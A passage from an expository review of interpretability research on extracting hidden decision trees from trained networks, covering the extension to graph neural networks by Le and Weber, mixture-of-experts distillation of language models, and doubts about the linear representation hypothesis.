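The program recovered nearly correct trees after testing very few of the possible paths, which supports the hypothesis for these networks. But the networks had learned a small tree because their training data came from one. Boix-Adserà leaves experiments on other data for later work and notes that many networks learn functions that no small tree can represent. Image classifiers are probably among them, since Liu and colleagues' distilled axis-aligned tree of depth 8 reached only 81% accuracy on MNIST.

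### Extensions to graphs and language models

*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) gives an example of a simple rule that needs an enormous tree. The rule decides whether two points in a graph are linked directly or through one other point. Suppose the two have no direct link and there are ten possible intermediate points. To answer "no", a tree must establish that each intermediate point lacks a link to at least one of the two. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ graphs in which each intermediate point lacks exactly one of these links, and each graph needs its own leaf. Each additional intermediate point doubles this number.

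A program can solve the task by repeating a simple local rule, in which each point checks whether any of its neighbours has been reached. Le and Weber therefore extract a small tree for the local rule and place it in a graph neural network, which repeatedly applies the rule at every point. They prove a guarantee similar to Boix-Adserà's, but the running time grows exponentially with the number of points, so the method is efficient only for graphs of a fixed, small size.

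Le and Weber's experiments are much less successful than Boix-Adserà's. On graphs with six points, the original networks were 100% accurate for rules of depth 2 and 3, while the extracted models reached about 75% and 90%. For depth 2, one run tested all 1,734 candidate paths and reached only 75.7%, so an incomplete search cannot be the only cause. The probes also worked badly, with an average squared error on test data of 0.21 at depth 2 and 0.33 at depth 3. Always guessing a 0-or-1 feature's average would give an error of at most 0.25. The networks may therefore have solved the task without representing the paths in the way the theorem requires.

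*Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It proposes guessing what structure a trained model contains, then distilling the model into a restricted class with that structure to see whether it can reproduce the original behaviour. If the restricted model fails, the guess was probably wrong or the training inadequate. If it succeeds, the structure is sufficient to produce the behaviour, but the original model may produce it in another way. The structure guessed in this paper is a mixture of experts, a relative of Jordan and Jacobs's soft trees. The paper describes the work on hidden decision trees as a restricted version of the same approach with synthetic data.

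The linear representation hypothesis may also fail in language models. *MindCraft* (2025) describes an opposing view that models represent some concepts as curved shapes instead of directions. In its example, the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve. Boix-Adserà's assumption would require a weighted sum of hidden units to equal exactly 0 for every early year and exactly 1 for every late one. This is unlikely if the years are spread out along a curve, although a weighted sum might still separate early years from late ones.
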